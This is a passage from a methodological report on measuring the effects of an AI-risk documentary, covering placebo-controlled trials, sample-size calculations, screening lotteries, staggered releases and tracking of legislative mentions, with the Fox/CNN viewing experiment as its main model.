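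5. Survey both halves again after a day, a month and six months, with questionnaires that cover many subjects and do not mention either film.
6. At the very end of the last survey, ask everyone whether they have seen the AI documentary.

A placebo film ensures that both groups get the same payment and give up the same evening, so only the content of the film differs. In *Content that’s as good as contact?* (2025), Ankori-Karlinsky, Blair and colleagues used a film about wildebeest migration as the placebo in a trial of a 50-minute documentary about a workshop for Democrats and Republicans. They also tested two five-minute versions of the documentary. An AI film's distributor could also test short versions to learn whether the full film does more than a clip.

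Researchers need to disguise the purpose of the follow-up surveys, as Mathur and colleagues did in their trials of a film about meat. *A Placebo Design to Detect Spillovers from an Education-Entertainment Experiment in Uganda* (Wilke, Green and Cooper, 2019) describes an experiment with short dramas in which the researchers waited two months, asked about a wide range of topics and left the question about attendance until last.

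If a survey finds no change in a film's viewers, the film may have had no effect, or the questions may have been too insensitive to detect one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested subtle differences in wording, so it added a group who read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check that its survey could detect a shift at all. Adding a small group like this to a film study, alongside the viewers and the control group, would make a finding of no change much more informative.

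### How many people it takes

Some of the people offered money will not watch, and they dilute the result. Suppose the offer raises viewing of the AI film by 20 percentage points, and viewing shifts opinion by 0.2 standard deviations. The average difference between the two halves is then

0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, while accepting a 5% risk of declaring one that doesn't. Those two choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the bell curve, and the number of people needed in each group is

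2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 9,800.

The sample a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it is trying to detect, so halving the difference quadruples the sample. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives an example from political canvassing. If canvassers reach everyone they are sent to and change opinion by 5 points, a study needs 3,200 survey responses. If they reach only one person in five, it needs about 80,000, and the cost rises from $20,800 to $520,000.

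The cheapest solution is to first ask people whether they would watch a film for money, then randomly assign films only to those who say yes. If 80% of them watch their assigned film, the groups differ by 0.16 standard deviations and each needs about 610 people.

Surveying people before the film reduces the required sample further, because researchers can use each person's earlier answers to subtract much of the ordinary variation between people. The reduction depends on how closely earlier and later answers correlate. In Annenberg's panel, the correlation over four months was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country, which cuts the required sample by 0.64², or 41%. Background data are a poor substitute. Broockman and colleagues cite a study in which commercial and administrative records explained only 0.5% of the variation in how people meant to vote.

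| Who takes part | Rise in viewing | Effect on each viewer | People per group | People per group, with a survey beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the panel | 20 points | 0.2 | 9,800 | 5,800 |
| Only people who agree to watch | 80 points | 0.2 | 610 | 360 |
| Only people who agree to watch | 80 points | 0.1 | 2,450 | 1,450 |

The last row may be the most realistic. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations equals 10 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, which is a lot for one evening's viewing. Viewers' estimates of the danger would probably rise by two to seven points, or roughly 0.07 to 0.23 standard deviations if individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points.

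If researchers randomize only among people willing to watch the film for money, the results apply to that group, which represents neither the whole public nor the film's natural audience. In the first survey, researchers can show everyone a list of ten films and ask which they would choose to watch unpaid. They can then estimate the effect separately for people who picked the AI film, although that group will be small.

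### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The best model for such a study is a 2020 experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. They tested what happens when regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, watch its rival CNN instead. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, describes how they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. They invited these households by letter to take paid surveys, and asked which evening hours they would be willing to spend on a new channel.

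Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned only people who were willing to take part. They offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks and left the other 459 to watch what they liked, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. They gave the first group pop quizzes to check that its members were watching, and the members answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly. Members of this group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or more than 20 hours in all.

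Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that three days after the payments stopped, Broockman and Kalla found the CNN group less likely than the others to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more worried about COVID-19. The CNN group also rated Donald Trump about three points lower on a warmth scale, and were more likely to think that Fox would hide his mistakes, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Their views on climate change, race and policing barely changed, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version that the *Journal of Politics* published in 2025, reports that people moderated their views on the subjects CNN had covered. An AI study should therefore ask mainly about claims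 that the film makes.

Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox, and their opinions had returned almost to where they started. Broockman and Kalla think partisan channels keep renewing their viewers' beliefs. A documentary's effect might fade more slowly, because its viewers don't usually return to a channel that argues against it every night. But a documentary also runs under two hours, and if 20 hours of CNN produced changes this small, a film-maker should not count on an effect of 0.2 that lasts six months.

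One encouraging result is that the participants, who were mostly strong Trump supporters and disliked CNN, accepted some of what they heard. Sceptics of AI risk might also listen to a documentary about it, if someone could get them to watch.

### Actions as well as opinions

Broockman and Kalla, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, cautioned that their experiment was poorly suited to measuring donations, politicians' behaviour or coverage in other media. Campaigners care about all three, and researchers can add measures of some of them to an encouragement design at little cost. One of the later surveys could give every participant a small bonus to keep or divide among several charities, one of which works on AI risk. It could also offer draft messages to a member of Congress on four or five issues, or the chance to join a mailing list, and record who accepts. Offering several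 causes helps hide the study's purpose.

Measuring a mix of easy and demanding actions is more informative than measuring a single one. Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues found that their documentary made people more interested in efforts to reduce hostility between the parties, but no more willing to invest in them. Researchers who measured only interest would have overestimated the film's effect.

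Measuring a film's effect on rare actions takes far larger samples than measuring its effect on opinions. If 1% of the placebo group write to their representative and the film doubles that to 2%, each group needs about 2,300 people to detect the difference. If the film raises the share only to 1.2%, each group needs about 43,000. Few evaluations could pay for samples that large, so a study of ordinary size can detect a large increase in activism but cannot rule out a small one that might still matter.

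The Center for Humane Technology can already count downloads of its discussion guide to *The AI Doc* and sign-ups to the Human Movement. These totals are weak evidence of the film's influence, because keen people would sign up to something anyway. The organisers could also randomly vary the request that viewers see at the end, asking some to write to their representative and others to attend a local meeting. This would cost almost nothing and show which request works best, though it would not measure the film's influence.

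### Screenings and releases by lot

To find out whether a film helps people organise, researchers have to study places. A campaign that gets many offers to host screenings could randomly choose half of the hosts to receive the film immediately and supply the rest three months later. During those three months, researchers would count public meetings, council motions and local news stories in both groups of towns. Because all of the hosts would have asked for the film and the order would be random, the choice of towns would not bias the comparison, as it may have done for *Gasland*.

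The difficulty is finding enough towns. Suppose 10% of the waiting towns hold a public meeting about AI in that time. With 100 towns in each half, the screenings would have to raise the figure to about 25% for the study to detect the difference reliably. The *Gasland* study estimated a 45% increase in protests and meetings. An increase of that size would raise the figure only to 14.5%, and detecting it would require about 830 towns in each half. A campaign as large as the one for *The Social Dilemma*, whose producers counted more than 5,000 screenings, could run a study of that size.

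Wilke and colleagues show that such lotteries are practical. They ran free film festivals in 56 Ugandan villages in 2015 and 112 in 2016, and showed short dramas about teacher absenteeism, abortion stigma or violence against women during the intervals of popular American films. They chose by lottery which dramas each village saw. The villages were at least four kilometres apart, so people were unlikely to walk to another village's screening. Because people came for the main films, the audiences should have been similar whichever dramas they saw.

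Two months later, people who had attended held noticeably different attitudes on all three subjects, although the videos about violence worked only after the team rewrote and reshot them. The absenteeism videos still had a substantial effect after eight months. But there was little sign that viewers had passed the messages on. Only 19% of the people surveyed had attended, while another 41% had friends or relatives who had, so even modest word of mouth would have added a lot to the videos' influence. This is a warning for campaigners who expect a film to spread through conversation, but the evidence comes from rural Uganda, and news coverage may carry a film's message further in a country with more media.

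A screening in an American town might draw 100 of 20,000 residents, or 0.5%, which is too few for a survey of the whole town to detect the film's effect. Counting meetings and motions avoids that problem because a few people can produce them.

A distributor can also stagger a release, so that places the film has not yet reached serve as a comparison. Each step in the release of *The AI Doc* happened across the United States at once, which left no such places. Availability differed between countries by accident. On the day of the Netflix release, an Australian reader of the Center for Humane Technology's announcement complained that the film was not on Amazon Prime there. Such gaps are weak evidence, since countries also differ in their news and politics. It would be better to put US television markets in random order and advertise the film in a new batch every two weeks. When comparing places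 for *An Inconvenient Truth*, Jacobsen had to work around a distributor that favoured liberal areas, and a random order would remove that bias.

### Searches, newspapers and bills

Search data suit a staggered release because they are free and available by region and day. Researchers should track searches for the film's title separately from searches for its subject, since a rise in title searches shows only that people have heard of the film. If searches for AI regulation rose in markets where the film was advertised but not in the others, that would suggest the film had made people curious about the issue.

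Researchers can count newspaper articles on AI policy and calculate the share that mention the film, as Vasi's team did for *Gasland*. They should leave out reviews and awards coverage, which would inflate both figures.

Influence on laws is harder to measure, because there are few laws and researchers cannot randomly assign them. Before the release, a researcher has to save every relevant bill and note each sponsor's position. Afterwards, the researcher searches hearing transcripts, committee reports and press releases for the film's title, the names of its interviewees and its distinctive phrases, then sorts the mentions by how the film was used. A legislator may use a film as an illustration, give it as a reason for acting or take a provision from its campaign, and only the last two suggest influence. If a provision was already in a draft before the release, the film did not inspire it.

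It is easy to read too much into one mention of *The AI Doc*. The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026), which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also published on its website, uses the film to argue that Congress cannot stay passive. The article shows that the film reached people who write about policy, but not that it changed their minds, so it belongs in the log as an argument made with the film's help.

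Coincidences in timing deserve even less weight. *What Are the Odds?* (Becker, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, makes much of the film reaching Netflix in the same week as a Senate "kill switch" bill. The push for AI legislation had begun before the Netflix release. The March cinema release could have prompted the bill, but showing that would require drafts or interviews.

Interviews should include the staff of legislators who opposed a bill, since supporters have more reason to flatter a campaign. Officials may also be influenced by a film they never mention. Researchers could detect this by inviting a random half of legislators' offices to a private screening and tracking what both halves do. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so low attendance would be a bigger problem than sample size. If 5% of uninvited offices sponsor an AI bill, a study with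 430 offices in each half could detect a rise to 10% among invited offices. But if only one invited office in five sent anyone, sponsorship among those that attended would have to reach 30% to produce that rise, so the study would detect only a very powerful film's influence.

### When the news interferes

Democracy Now!'s October broadcast about *The AI Doc* noted that AI-driven hacks and other incidents had alarmed people since the film came out. Such news would distort a before-and-after comparison but not a randomised one, because it reaches both groups. If worry about AI rises after an incident by eight points among people who saw a placebo film and by ten among people who saw the documentary, the documentary's effect is two points. Broockman and Kalla ran their experiment during a pandemic and two months before a presidential election, and their comparison was still sound because both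 groups lived through the same events.

News can still change the size of the effect, either by leaving the film little to add or by reminding viewers of the film. Running the study in two or more waves, about a month apart, gives some protection. If the film has a much larger effect in one wave than in another, an incident between them may be the reason, though each wave will be too small to prove it.

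Researchers should also keep a dated list of major AI news stories and decide, before seeing any results, which questions and surveys will count as the main test. Otherwise they may be tempted to blame the news for a disappointing survey and credit the film for a good one. The list is the main safeguard when measuring searches, newspaper coverage and bills, where there may be no control group. If searches jump on a day with both a Netflix release and a major hack, researchers should not attribute the jump to either one.

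### What funders' evaluations can show

The evaluations that film-makers and their backers publish, such as those of *The Social Dilemma* and *unseen*, tend to rely on totals, audience surveys and success stories. Attendance figures show that a campaign took place and help in working out dilution. A survey at the door can show who came and whether they liked the film. Success stories sometimes reveal a route to influence that nobody planned to measure, such as the phone calls that led to the DPT parents' group. None of these measures can show what would have happened without the film, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for another.

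Funders also have an interest in good news, and when a report leaves out a film's failures, readers are unlikely to notice. The best protection is to hire outside researchers and agree in advance to publish whatever they find.

Some organisations have already paid for or sought stronger tests. BBC Media Action's *Can Mass Media Cause Change?* (2016) describes a randomised trial of the charity's own health drama on Bangladeshi television. *The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in Ethiopia of documentaries funded by the Social Equity Venture Fund. The makers of the workshop documentary asked Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues for an independent evaluation to support their case for wider distribution. The researchers published a mixed result, with less hostility between the parties but no more investment in the cause.

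Funders can reasonably object that a trial of individual viewers misses the organising that many films are meant to support. This is a reason to also assign screenings by lottery, not to rely on testimonials. Trials have also become cheaper. Broockman and colleagues calculate that researchers can cut the cost of a canvassing experiment from more than $1 million to about $20,000 by combining online surveys, a survey beforehand, several questions per topic and a placebo.

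### A minimum plan

A distributor could usefully evaluate a film with a trial, a lottery and a log. The trial should run before the public release, when almost nobody in the placebo group could have seen the film. About ten weeks before release, outside researchers recruit 2,000 adults from an online panel who agree to watch an unnamed documentary for money. The researchers ask them about AI and other subjects, and publish the analysis plan. They then randomly assign 1,000 people to watch the AI film and the other 1,000 to watch a placebo film. Half of the participants watch immediately, and the other half watch a month later.

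Paying people $15 an hour to watch a 104-minute film, as Broockman and Kalla did for their viewers' time, costs $26 a viewer, or about $42,000 for 1,600 viewers. Four surveys at $5 a response add at most $40,000, so the total is roughly $80,000 before the researchers' time and the panel company's fee. That is about 6% of what *The AI Doc* took in its first two weeks in American cinemas.

Some participants will drop out of the trial. In Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues' study, 82% of participants answered a survey about five days after the film and 63% answered one after about 50 days. If the AI trial has similar response rates and 80% of participants watch the film, it could reliably detect an effect on viewers of about 0.13 standard deviations at first and 0.15 in the last survey. That is enough to tell whether a film changes minds substantially, but not to detect a small, lasting effect.

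The lottery measures the film's effect on organising. Everyone who asks to host a screening goes on a list, and a random half get the film first. With fewer than about 100 hosts in each half, the distributor should treat the result as a pilot. One person can keep the log, saving the existing bills before the release and then recording the main AI news and each mention of the film in hearings, bills and press releases.

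A distributor who can afford only two surveys after the film should drop the next-day survey, because it is the most likely to overstate the film's effect.
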